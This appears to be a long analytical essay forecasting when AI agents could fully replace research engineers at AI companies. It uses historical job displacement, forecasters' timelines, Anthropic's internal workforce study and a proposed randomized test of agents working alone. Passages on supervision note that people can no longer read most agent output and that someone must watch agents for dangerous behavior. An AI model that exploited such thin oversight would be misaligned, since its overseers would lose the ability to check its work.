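*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives some reason to expect a smaller effect. Barnett estimated how much computing power went into developing 36 improvements to the main training phase of two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the improvements that took significant resources, the computing power required doubled each year. But Barnett doubts that limits on computing power would be enough on their own to slow progress greatly.

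An agreement like this would mostly delay the arrival of AI that can do the whole job, whereas the New York printers' union delayed the use of computers that already worked. If the limit also covered the chips that run agents, companies would have a reason to use people instead. But at the costs above, the limit would have to make chips about eleven times as valuable before an hour of an agent's work cost as much as an hour of an engineer's.

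### Building the machine they adopt

AT&T made its own switches and still took almost six decades to convert its network, so AI companies won't necessarily automate faster than others just because they build the technology themselves.

A stronger reason to expect fast adoption is that AI improves while companies are adopting it. Replacing the switches in a telephone exchange took years of preparation, but an AI company can put a better model behind all its agents in a day. By autumn, engineers may routinely hand over a task that they couldn't hand over in spring, without having changed anything else.

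AI can also help redesign the work around it. Coding agents can write the tests, tools and instructions that other agents need, whereas a mechanical switch couldn't help AT&T reorganize its exchanges.

Rapid improvement can be a reason to wait, because a team that spends two months reorganizing its work around one model may find that the next model makes the effort unnecessary. Managers still have to agree on who may approve an expensive run and who is responsible if it fails. But with a new model every few months, these delays are more likely to last months than decades.

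The table gives a judgment on each cause:

| Cause of delay | Inside an AI company | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | Weakens, and may reverse | Agents use existing tools, and later it may be easier to automate the remaining tasks than to mix people and agents |
| Fixed cost and scale | Weakens | Every team can use a model once the company has trained it |
| Cost of the machine | Weakens for single tasks | Agents are cheap per hour, but dismissing all the engineers saves relatively little |
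| Licenses and union contracts | Weakens | Engineers have neither |
| Trust | Persists | Research is hard to check, and rare decisions provide little evidence |
| Demand for the product | Persists until the last tasks | Companies in a race want more research, if they have the chips to test it |
| Scarce computing power | New | It can slow research, but gives engineers little protection |
| Safety policies and agreements to slow down | New | They could delay capable AI, but don't reserve work for people |
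| Frequent replacement of the machine | New | Each model needs a new track record, although it may also do more of the work |

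## How soon could research engineers be fully replaced?

By November 2026, several forecasters who follow AI research closely thought AI would probably become able to take over that research during 2027. Others thought this less likely, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. The forecasters disagree less than these dates suggest, because the dates refer to different events, none of which is an AI company ceasing to employ research engineers. That would probably happen within months or a few years of AI becoming able to do the whole job, but it is much less certain when AI will reach that point.

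### Dates from the historical cases

The six roles compared earlier took about 20 to 70 years to nearly disappear after they began to decline. AI companies still seem to be adding research engineers, so this role's decline has not begun. If it began in 2027 and also took 20 to 70 years, the role would nearly disappear between 2047 and 2097.

Measuring from a technology's invention gives a different answer. In *To predict the future of work with AI, study the past*, published in his newsletter Forked Lightning, the economist David Deming uses electricity as an example. Michael Faraday discovered how to generate electricity with magnets in 1832, and Thomas Edison patented a light bulb in 1880. Electricity drove about half of American factory machinery by the early 1920s, about 90 years after Faraday's discovery and 40 years after Edison's patent. Deming also cites research by Diego Comin and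 Bart Hobijn, which found that 166 countries adopted new technologies about 45 years after their invention. He dates the invention of generative AI to between 2014 and 2017 and suggests that adoption could take another four decades.

The table shows several historical intervals applied to research engineers, assuming that AI can do the whole job in 2027 and that the number of engineers starts to fall that year.

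| Interval | Length | Starting date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention to adoption by a typical country | 45 years | 2017 | 2062 |
| Start of decline to near disappearance | 20–70 years | 2027 | 2047–2097 |
| Fastest phase of the decline | 4–13 years | 2027 | 2031–2040 |
| Changeover at one workplace | 6 months to 3 years | 2027 | 2027–2030 |

The longest displacement times reflect delays that AI companies don't face. Projectionists and locomotive firemen were losing work to falling demand long before the final change, and telephone companies had to equip thousands of small exchanges to replace their operators. Without those three roles, the range narrows to 20 to 30 years. The other three roles also had specific causes of delay. Job guarantees kept typesetters employed, flight engineers stayed as long as the old aircraft flew, and elevator operators' employers were spread over thousands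 of buildings, whereas a handful of companies do most of the leading AI research.

Each exclusion is reasonable, but together they remove nearly all the evidence. The last row of the table rests only on telephone exchanges, which took two to three years to prepare for a cutover, and on the questions Claude took over from Jones and his colleagues in six months. Companies will also find research harder to check than a telephone connection or an answer to a colleague's question, so a few years is a safer guess than six months for the time between a capable machine and the end of the role.

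The weakest assumption is that AI will be able to do the whole job starting in 2027. If it can't until 2035, every date in the last three rows will be eight years later, and the history of elevators and telephones gives no reason to think 2027 is more likely than 2035.

### Extrapolating Anthropic's index

Anthropic's index offers a more direct way to estimate that starting date. In it, the share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to about 26 percent in August.

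A share that starts near zero and cannot exceed 100 percent often follows a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. If *p* is the share and *t* is the time in months, the curve is a straight line in the log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + bt$$

If February's share was exactly 1 percent, the log-odds rose from −4.60 to −1.05 in six months, or about 0.59 a month. At that rate, the share would reach 50 percent (log-odds of 0) 1.8 months after August, around October 2026. It would reach 90 percent around February 2027 and 99 percent around June 2027.

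Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, got later dates from the same index. Mowshowitz quotes his estimate that Claude would be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and could plausibly be near full automation by the end of that year. "Near full automation" presumably requires more than leading, which may explain part of the difference. The choice of curve can explain the rest, because many curves pass through the same two points:

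| Curve | Claude leads 50% | Claude leads 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, from 1% in February | October 2026 | February 2027 |
| Logistic, from 0.1% in February | September 2026 | November 2026 |
| Logistic that levels off at 60% | November 2026 | never |
| Straight line from 1% | February 2027 | November 2027 |

All four fit perfectly. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent has two unknowns, *a* and *b*, so it can fit any two rising shares, which leaves no data to test it. The February figure was also only an upper limit, and a lower figure, as in the second row, brings the 90 percent date forward by more than two months. A third measurement would help a great deal, because the first curve puts Claude's share at about 75 percent in early December 2026 and the straight line puts it at 41 percent.

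Even an accurate curve would not forecast when research engineers could be fully replaced, because people still supervise the work that Claude leads. The index showed no fully autonomous work in August. We can't apply this method to full autonomy until Anthropic reports some, because a share of zero has no finite log-odds.

The work that AI can't yet do may also be the most important. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found that AI working entirely on its own could not yet contribute much to the parts of model training that matter most, although researchers reported "signs of life". AI could therefore automate 90 percent of tasks without automating any of those parts.

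### Extrapolating uplift

The AI Futures Project used to forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder, its coding milestone, mainly from time horizons. This method requires a guess about how long a task AI must be able to complete before a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his guess from three years to one year, at an 80 percent success rate, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, as he estimates, that change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months.

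In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues switched to giving the most weight to coding uplift, since they were less unsure of the level that corresponds to an Automated Coder. They assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. AI that gives no help leaves an engineer's speed multiplied by 1, so subtracting 1 isolates the gain. If $U_0$ is today's uplift and the gain doubles every *d* months, then uplift after *t* months is

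$$U(t) = 1 + (U_0 - 1)\,2^{t/d}$$

and it reaches the level required for an Automated Coder, $U_{AC}$, after

$$t = d\,\log_2\frac{U_{AC}-1}{U_0-1}$$

months. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

When one estimate is changed at a time, the date depends more on today's uplift and the doubling time than on the required uplift. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the figure from the project's full model, delays the date only to September 2028. Kokotajlo considered 1.04 roughly the lowest plausible value for today's uplift, because it was the smaller of the two gains in METR's follow-up trial. Using that value makes the current gain 25 times smaller and delays the date to April 2030. Lengthening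 the doubling time from 5 months to 10 delays it nearly as much, to early 2030.

The doubling time is also hard to measure. In surveys of Anthropic staff, coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model in the later survey, was above the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly because he deferred to researchers who thought growth was slower. If staff exaggerate their uplift by a constant factor, this distorts the starting level more than the growth rate. But they may exaggerate more as the tools become more impressive.

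Under the formula, the fourfold disagreement over current uplift changes the Automated Coder's arrival date by only 13 months. Kwa estimates an uplift of 2.5 and Cotra about 10, although hers covers research labor as a whole. If the true coding uplift in November 2026 were 2.5, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. If it were 10, the date would be April 2027.

The three forecasters' overall estimates, which also draw on a fuller model, were much more uncertain than a single calculation suggests. Kokotajlo gave a 10 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2027 and 90 percent by April 2030. Lifland's 10 and 90 percent dates were June 2027 and October 2070.

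### Why the November forecast moved into 2027

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the project's forecasts within days. Lifland and colleagues estimated from it that AI was producing a 1.7-fold speedup, which surprised them. Even in their most aggressive forecast, Kokotajlo's from August, the chance of a speedup that large by November 2026 was less than 4 percent.

In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50 percent chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher, the project's milestone for research as a whole, would arrive before 2029. In November, all the authors of the update thought it would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They used several methods:

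| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate the labor uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| Extrapolate how much uplift each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple feedback model by Davidson | during 2027 |
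| Keep only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

The first three methods don't account for further acceleration from AI, so their dates may be too late. The labor estimate relies on self-reports, which may be too optimistic, so its date may be too early. Davidson's model applies only if AI research keeps accelerating without extra computing power.

The last method starts with thousands of possible futures from the project's model and keeps only those in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November. In most of these, AI already had better research taste, and they also include the effect of further automation. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the predicted dates moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 is less steep than the rise in most of the simulations that reached 1.7 by November.

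Filtering the simulations is a sensible way to update on surprising evidence if the model is right apart from its estimates of a few quantities, but it can't correct for a cause that the model leaves out. An outcome with less than a 4 percent chance under the model is also a reason to doubt the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and could not reach strong conclusions.

The methods' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they share data. All of them use measurements of progress or automation at Anthropic, and several depend on METR's guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If AI accounts for only 44 percent of it, as Tadepalli estimates, a doubling of progress implies an AI speedup of about 1.36 ($2^{0.44}$) rather than 1.7. The lower figure would have been much less unexpected under the August model. Lifland and colleagues published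 quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They acknowledged that they might have made modeling errors but thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

### What each date refers to

In the podcast conversation *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo said that AI companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate the AI research process in 2027, but that it could also happen in 2028 or 2029. Erdil was much more skeptical about what would follow, and put the chance of an intelligence explosion within three years at 10 to 20 percent.

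Erdil is describing a feedback loop in which AI systems use a fixed pool of computing power and data so much more efficiently that they produce perhaps ten years of progress in six months. He doesn't think there is enough evidence to be highly confident in such a loop. According to Patel, Kokotajlo puts the probability at more than 50 percent. Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation seems to refer to human work in general, not to AI research.

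Erdil still expects AI to keep improving. He thinks that in 2027 it will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online game store, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

The table sets these forecasts beside several others:

| Source | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | Claude leads research at Anthropic | mid-2027 |
| Todd | Research there is near full automation | plausibly by the end of 2027 |
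| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | probably in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | Fully automated AI research | slightly over 50% in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | a little under 50% in 2027 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | goal of March 2028 |
| METR's simple model | 99% automation of AI research and development | about 2032 |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion | 10–20% within three years |
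| Erdil | Full automation | median of 2040 |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the AI Futures Project's update but worries that some people are overreacting. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slowed development. OpenAI's date is a goal, which is weaker evidence than a forecast. METR's model predates its investigation at Anthropic.

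The Superhuman AI Researcher is the milestone closest to full replacement of research engineers, but a company could reach it and still find people useful alongside the AI. If it arrived at the end of 2027 and companies needed another one to three years to trust it with everything, the role would end between late 2028 and late 2030. If it arrived in 2032, the same delay would put the end of the role between 2033 and 2035.

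### Replacement without an explosion

Research engineers could be replaced soon even if an intelligence explosion is unlikely, because an explosion also requires progress to keep accelerating after AI takes over research. Someone might see an 80 percent chance that AI takes over research before 2029, and a 25 percent chance that an explosion soon follows if it does. That gives a 20 percent chance of an explosion. Someone else could reach the same 20 percent by putting the chance of a takeover at 40 percent and the chance that an explosion follows at 50 percent. Both agree with Erdil about the explosion, but the first person thinks replacement is twice as likely as the second does.

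Davidson also separates the two questions. After METR's report, he became much more confident that AI would soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate until it produced superintelligence. That acceleration depends on a loop in which better AI provides more research labor, the labor increases the total research effort, and the effort produces better AI.

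Whether the loop sustains itself depends on all three stages together. Suppose each improvement leads to another one *r* times as large. If *r* is 0.6, the improvements shrink toward zero and add up to 2.5 times the first one, since $1/(1-0.6) = 2.5$. If *r* is 0.9, they add up to ten times the first one. If *r* is 1 or above, the improvements never shrink, and progress continues until something else limits it. A modest error in estimating any stage can therefore change the forecast from progress that dies out to progress that sustains itself.

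Davidson thinks the recent evidence most strengthens the case for the first stage, because a moderate improvement in AI produced a large increase in research labor. It strengthens the case for the second stage less, because a shortage of computing power could still limit research later. It slightly strengthens the case for the third, because part of the acceleration came from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. He argues that skeptics who think AI contributed little to the acceleration should revise their view of the third stage more, because something else must have made progress faster.

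Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, even without sustained acceleration. Whether progress keeps accelerating has little effect on whether research engineers lose their jobs. A company could stop needing them in 2029 and then improve its models at a fast but steady rate for years.

If AI speeds up the research needed to automate research engineers' remaining tasks, they could be fully replaced sooner than a straight extrapolation suggests. But this speedup could bring full replacement forward by a year and still be too weak to sustain an explosion in AI progress.

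### How earlier forecasts turned out

The best-known forecast of mass automation has so far proved too fast. Frey and Osborne estimated in 2013 that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation, and Forked Lightning gives their time frame as "a decade or two". Eleven years later the US had 22 million more jobs, and Frey and Osborne had softened their claim by 2019. Two decades have not yet passed, and total employment is a poor test because new jobs can replace automated ones. But the occupations they judged fully automatable still exist, which is better evidence against their forecast.

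Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described a scenario in which AI automated coding and then reached superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. Critics often mistake the scenario for their median forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that the scenario's quantitative measures had progressed at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the best model scored 74.5 percent in mid-2025, below the predicted 85. However, OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

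In 2026 some careful forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress. In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below about 40 hours. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so she had already allowed for some acceleration. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that took people more than 8 hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time. Cotra then raised her year-end guess to over 100 hours.

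Cotra also gave a reason why the last stage of automation might take less time than it seems. People routinely divide months-long projects among several workers, which they can rarely do with an hour of debugging. AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much larger projects by splitting them up, without needing a time horizon of several years. She doubts that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

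Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made a similar error. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, whereas METR's estimates imply about 1.7. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* argued that full automation of AI research before 2028 would mostly require a large breakthrough that broke existing trends. That forecast could still prove correct, but faster progress in 2026 has made it look less likely.

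Some of the AI Futures Project's forecasts moved a long way in a few months. The dates below are medians for the Automated Coder:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Over about eight months, Kokotajlo's median shifted earlier by roughly two years. Forecasters who use all the available evidence should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so several revisions in the same direction suggest that they were reacting too slowly. But three forecasts are too few to establish this, and the same new models influenced each revision.

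The errors also changed direction within the year. In February 2026, the comparison with AI 2027 suggested that progress was about a third slower than in the scenario. By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Lengthening every forecast in February to correct for excessive optimism would therefore have moved the forecasts further from the evidence available in November.

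## Which signals would come before full automation?

Forecasts of when AI could replace research engineers have shifted by years within a few months, so it is useful to watch for changes that would come earlier inside AI companies. In earlier occupations, employers often stopped hiring beginners long before they dismissed anyone. They also redesigned other work around the machine, ran some sites without the role, and kept people at other sites only to handle exceptions. In chess, people could still improve a program's results for years after it surpassed them, but eventually they no longer could.

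Anthropic showed the early signs by late 2026. Junior staff made up a much smaller share of its technical hires, and it was reorganizing work around agents. But the agents still spent most of their session time waiting for people, and the company was still adding technical staff.

### Junior hiring

An employer can shrink a role without layoffs by not replacing people who leave. If a share *q* of the workforce leaves each year, $(1-q)^t$ of it remains after *t* years. Up to 40 percent of telephone operators left in a typical year, so a company that stopped hiring could be down to 22 percent of its operators in three years. If 10 percent left each year, 73 percent would remain after three years.

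A hiring stop is likely to affect beginners first. They tend to do well-defined tasks, which are automated early, and training them is worth the expense only if the role lasts. Job postings should change first, then hires, then the makeup of the staff.

Anthropic's figures fit that order. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's workforce using employment records, logs of AI use, calendars, surveys and interviewers' score sheets. The study also included interviews with 17 employees, according to Park's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a detailed summary on a Korean developers' forum. Between March 2025 and June 2026, juniors fell from 21 to 14 percent of technical staff and from 27 to 9 percent of technical hires. By the end of that period, only 6 percent of technical job postings were for juniors.

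In the company's other departments, juniors still made up about a quarter of both hires and staff, so a general preference for experienced people is an unlikely explanation. In an April 2026 survey, roughly one in three managers of machine-learning teams and one in five managers of software teams said AI had reduced their hiring.

AI may not explain the whole fall, however. According to the study, as quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), talk of lower demand for juniors began in January 2026, and postings fell most steeply from December 2025. Any drop earlier in 2025 may have had other causes, such as a fast-growing company attracting more experienced applicants.

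The qualities Anthropic looks for in new hires have also changed. Wilmers and colleagues used an automated classifier to count the skills interviewers mentioned in their notes on several thousand people hired since 2024. Mentions of autonomy and judgment rose relative to mentions of technical expertise and implementation. The O-ring account would predict this, since judgment becomes more valuable when machines do the steps around it.

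Hochstein (2026) worries in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that an industry without junior engineers will eventually have no senior ones. A company would not have this worry if it expected AI to replace its senior engineers soon, or if it planned to recruit senior engineers from competitors. Low junior hiring is therefore weak evidence of how long managers expect the role to last.

The researchers work for the company they studied, and it published no raw data that outsiders could use to reproduce the results. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026) reports that researchers quoted by the *Guardian* questioned the motives behind the study and its framing shortly before Anthropic's expected public share sale. Investors may well pay more for a company whose product replaces expensive staff. The fall in junior job postings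 is easier to trust than most of the study's figures, because anyone who saved the company's job advertisements can check it.

Anthropic has mostly moved people to other work instead of dismissing them. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a product design team that used to write short texts for the company's website. AI took over the writing in spring 2026, and the team began writing prompts and tests for Claude. Employees with at least a year at the company were 50 percent more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025.

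### Young developers in the wider economy

Other employers also seem to be cutting hiring before they lay people off. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports few layoffs but reduced hiring, based on 66 interviews that the company's economists conducted at 58 businesses that use Claude. The interviews covered only Anthropic's customers, so they cannot show whether companies that don't use AI also cut hiring.

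Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues ran a larger test in a 2025 paper, "Canaries in the Coal Mine", using monthly data from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 percent between late 2022 and July 2025, while the number of older developers grew. Across the occupations most exposed to AI, employment in this age group fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations, after allowing for changes that affected a whole firm. Anthropic has cited the paper as evidence of weaker growth in entry-level employment.

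The dispute is mainly about the cause. The decline began around the time ChatGPT came out, when few companies could have replaced anyone with it. Interest rates had just risen sharply, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a change in US tax rules had made software development more expensive. Controlling for firm-wide changes only partly rules out these explanations, because a company that needs to save money may stop hiring young developers first for reasons unrelated to AI. In the paper's favor, the pattern remained when Brynjolfsson and his colleagues excluded technology firms.

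Survey data show a weaker effect. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, measured each occupation's exposure by how people actually use Claude. According to TechInformed, they found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release, but tentative evidence of slower hiring at ages 22 to 25. The decline in hiring was 14 percent in relative terms and barely statistically significant. They note that it could also be explained by young people staying in their jobs, changing careers, or answering the survey inconsistently.

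The two results are compatible because a graduate who can't find a programming job and takes a different one reduces the number of young developers without becoming unemployed. Young women similarly found other work after their city's telephone exchange switched to dial. The fall in the number of young developers is fairly well established, but how much of it AI caused is not. The payroll figures also end in mid-2025, when coding agents were much less capable than they are now.

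### Work redesigned for agents

Before callers could dial, AT&T had to change its telephone numbers, its billing and the jobs of many employees besides its operators. Similar changes at an AI company would include tools built for agents, written specifications in place of conversations, and agents that manage other agents.

Some of this is already happening at Anthropic. Hochstein lists an agent that sorts requests from other agents, performance reviews of agents, and agents that check one another's output. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the study, which describes private work done in direct messages and unlogged meetings as "invisible, confusing, and discouraged". Agents presumably can't help with such work because they can't read it.

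Wilmers and colleagues call the work of managing and improving agents "meta-work". They used a classifier to label 2,000 one-line summaries of employees' chats with Claude, and the share labeled meta-work rose from 10 to 22 percent. Infrastructure teams had the highest share, at 29 percent. These are shares of chats, although some news accounts described them as shares of working time.

Redesigning roles and workplaces is an early but ambiguous signal, because the same changes also help people who direct agents. The businesses interviewed for *Working with AI* often got the most value from such changes, but most businesses are nowhere near operating without staff. A stronger signal would be Anthropic no longer maintaining tools that only people need, such as charts of a training run's progress. That would make it harder to return the work to people, just as a telephone company could not go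 back to operators once it had removed its switchboards.

### Anthropic's policy threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes another early signal as a threshold, a doubling in the rate of progress that the company observes or expects. Cotra explains that the July 2026 version compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and doesn't count acceleration from computing power or other inputs.

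The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speedup below 2, but the private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, the company thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR read both versions and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR judged that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

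The company's statements then changed within days. In an early November version of its prospectus, the document it must file before selling shares, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, it published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a public account of the model's abilities and risks, which stated with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold. On November 10, the company announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the last two statements are consistent, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

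Outsiders cannot check what a company expects, but including expectations in the threshold should make the warning come earlier. The warning may still have been late in this case. If METR's suspicion about the July models is right, the announcement came almost four months after the threshold was crossed, about as long as time horizons now take to double.

The measured acceleration also depends on the baseline. AI was already helping with research in the later part of METR's baseline period, which ended in October 2025, so an earlier baseline might show a larger acceleration. But the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate, which could have been higher than METR's average, and a higher baseline would show a smaller acceleration.

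The threshold could be met long before engineers' jobs are automated, because progress could stay at twice the old rate for years with the same people in place. When Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, it was still adding technical staff, and as of its latest index, no part of the work was fully autonomous.

### When people handle only exceptions

As machines improve, the remaining workers increasingly handle cases the machines can't. Telephone operators still handled emergency and assistance calls after callers could dial numbers themselves. The equivalent at an AI company would be engineers who step in only when an agent or a monitor alerts them to a problem.

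By August 2026, agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour that employees worked, and in the research organization the ratio was 19 to 1. These ratios include only sessions that employees started themselves, add together the hours of all the helper agents in a session, and are based on a 40-hour work week for employees. They exclude waits of more than 30 minutes but may include shorter ones.

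At a ratio of 19 to 1, a researcher who did nothing but supervise could spend about three minutes on each hour of an agent's work. Hochstein reports the study's estimate that the weekly output of one engineer's or researcher's agents would take 424 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Someone who spent half of a 40-hour week reading would get through less than 5 percent of it. Much of this output is probably not worth reading, but people are clearly no longer checking all of it word by word.

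But the agents still need people routinely, not just in exceptional cases. They spent about 80 percent of the time in these sessions waiting for human input, and Wilmers and colleagues concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck. If the agents didn't have to wait for people, the same sessions could finish in a fifth of the time.

That figure probably overstates how much people slow the research. An agent may be waiting because its user is at lunch, and it uses little computing power while other agents keep working. Hochstein notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. One engineer complained that agents ask for trivial help as urgently as they report serious problems.

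A better measure would be how often an agent needs something that only a person can provide. The company could record each request an agent makes to a person and have a second agent answer it without seeing the person's answer. If reviewers found the second agent's answer at least as good in 99 of 100 cases, people would be needed only for exceptions, even if they were still answering every request.

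Greater output is weaker evidence of this change. By August, engineers were making 5.1 times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) as in December 2025. Anthropic was also growing very quickly, so the researchers compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. They counted engineers as adopters from their first month with at least five agent sessions, and compared each person's output before and after adoption, adjusting for month-by-month changes that affected everyone. Engineers added considerably more code after adopting agents.

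The researchers acknowledge that engineers choose when to start using agents. If someone adopts them just as a project begins to need a lot of code, the comparison overstates how much of the increase is due to the agents. And an engineer who produces five times as much with agents may still be needed for all of that work.

### When people no longer improve the result

A company has little commercial reason to keep engineers in the work once agents do at least as well without them. To find out whether they do, it has to compare agents working alone with agents working alongside engineers. Comparing agents with engineers who have no AI would only show which is better, and engineers who are worse than the agents may still improve the agents' work, as human players once did with chess engines.

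In the employment study, Wilmers and colleagues made a similar comparison, matching code that agents wrote with code that the same person wrote by hand in the same month and part of the codebase. They found no difference in the share that engineers deleted or reversed within 90 days. But people had directed the agents and could reject bad code before saving it, so this shows that engineers and agents together produce lasting code, not how the agents would do alone.

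A company could learn more by checking whether the changes engineers make to agents' work justify the delay. Suppose that human review makes each experiment 2 percent more useful, but the delay means that agents complete 5 percent fewer experiments. Review then lowers total output by about 3 percent, even though every engineer catches mistakes. Review can start to lower output in routine debugging years before it does in choosing experiments, so a company that looks only at the average across all tasks could miss the ones that still need engineers.

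Companies might also run some whole teams without engineers before they do so everywhere, but the importance of this signal would depend on what those teams do. Push-button elevators ran without operators in private houses some sixty years before they did in busy offices. Similarly, projects that test ideas on small models may run without engineers before leading training runs do. Measuring the share of a company's research computing power used by projects without engineers would therefore be more useful than counting those projects.

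### Taking the engineers away

The most direct test is to remove the engineers from some projects for a fixed period. A company could randomly assign half of a large group of similar projects to agents alone and the other half to agents with engineers. Both groups would get the same computing power, including the chips that run the agents. People would set every project's goal at the start, then stay out of the agent-only projects for three months. Experts would then compare the results without knowing which group produced them.

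Someone would still have to watch the agents for dangerous behavior. That person could stop a project but not repair it, and a stopped project would count as a failure. The company would also have to record the time everyone else spent on each project. If managers or researchers quietly fixed the agents' mistakes, the engineers' work would have moved to other people, as elevator operators' work moved to passengers.

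Suppose the agents alone achieve a share *s* of what agents and engineers achieve together. Several values of *s* would matter:

| Result | Meaning if it held across the company's research |
|---|---|
| *s* = 0.5 | Engineers double the pace, so the company still depends on them |
| *s* above 0.75 | The company passes Cotra's dismissal test |
| *s* above about 0.8 to 0.9 | The company could gain by spending engineers' salaries on chips |
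| *s* above 1 | Engineers slow the research down |

A test would be evidence of whole-role automation only if it included choosing what to work on, projects with no ready-made score, and at least one very large training run. A high score on well-defined problems would not be enough, because Claude agents have already beaten Anthropic's researchers on one such problem.

The length of the test matters because a team of agents can rely for a while on plans and tools that people left behind. A one-week test would mostly measure how well the engineers had prepared for it. If the agents work at 95 percent of the normal pace in the first month but only 60 percent in the third, they have failed, although the average may look acceptable.

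Research results also vary a great deal. If the standard deviation is half the average result, a company needs about 63 projects in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 25 percent loss. With 20 per group, it could reliably detect only losses of about 44 percent or more. Thousands of small experiments would be plenty for such a test, but no company starts enough leading training runs, so the decision to leave those runs to agents will depend on judgment.

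A company in a race may not want to slow down half of its projects by removing people from them. The slowdown would shrink as agents improve. Companies could also learn something without any added delay by checking what their agents accomplish when most of the staff are on vacation.

### Why headcount misleads

The number of engineers can keep growing until shortly before their role ends, as in the earlier calculation with elastic demand. The number of elevator operators also rose until about the time Otis could replace them in busy office buildings.

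A group's headcount can grow while its share of staff shrinks, as Anthropic's figures show. Token Runner quotes the study as saying that the company tripled in size in a year while technical staff fell from 61 to 56 percent of the total. If these changes cover the same period as the fall in the junior share, the number of technical staff rose about 2.8-fold, and the number of junior technical staff rose about 1.8-fold even though their share of technical staff fell by a third. Anthropic also has 17 engineers for every product manager, according to Hochstein, and that ratio has been rising. Someone who looked only at these totals and ratios would conclude that engineers were becoming more important.

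Headcount, whether stable or falling, is weak evidence of whether machines can do engineers' work. It falls slowly even after a company stops hiring completely. If 10 percent of engineers leave each year, the company still has 95 percent of them six months later. It could also give the remaining engineers new titles, or have to dismiss some because of money problems or an agreement to slow down AI research.

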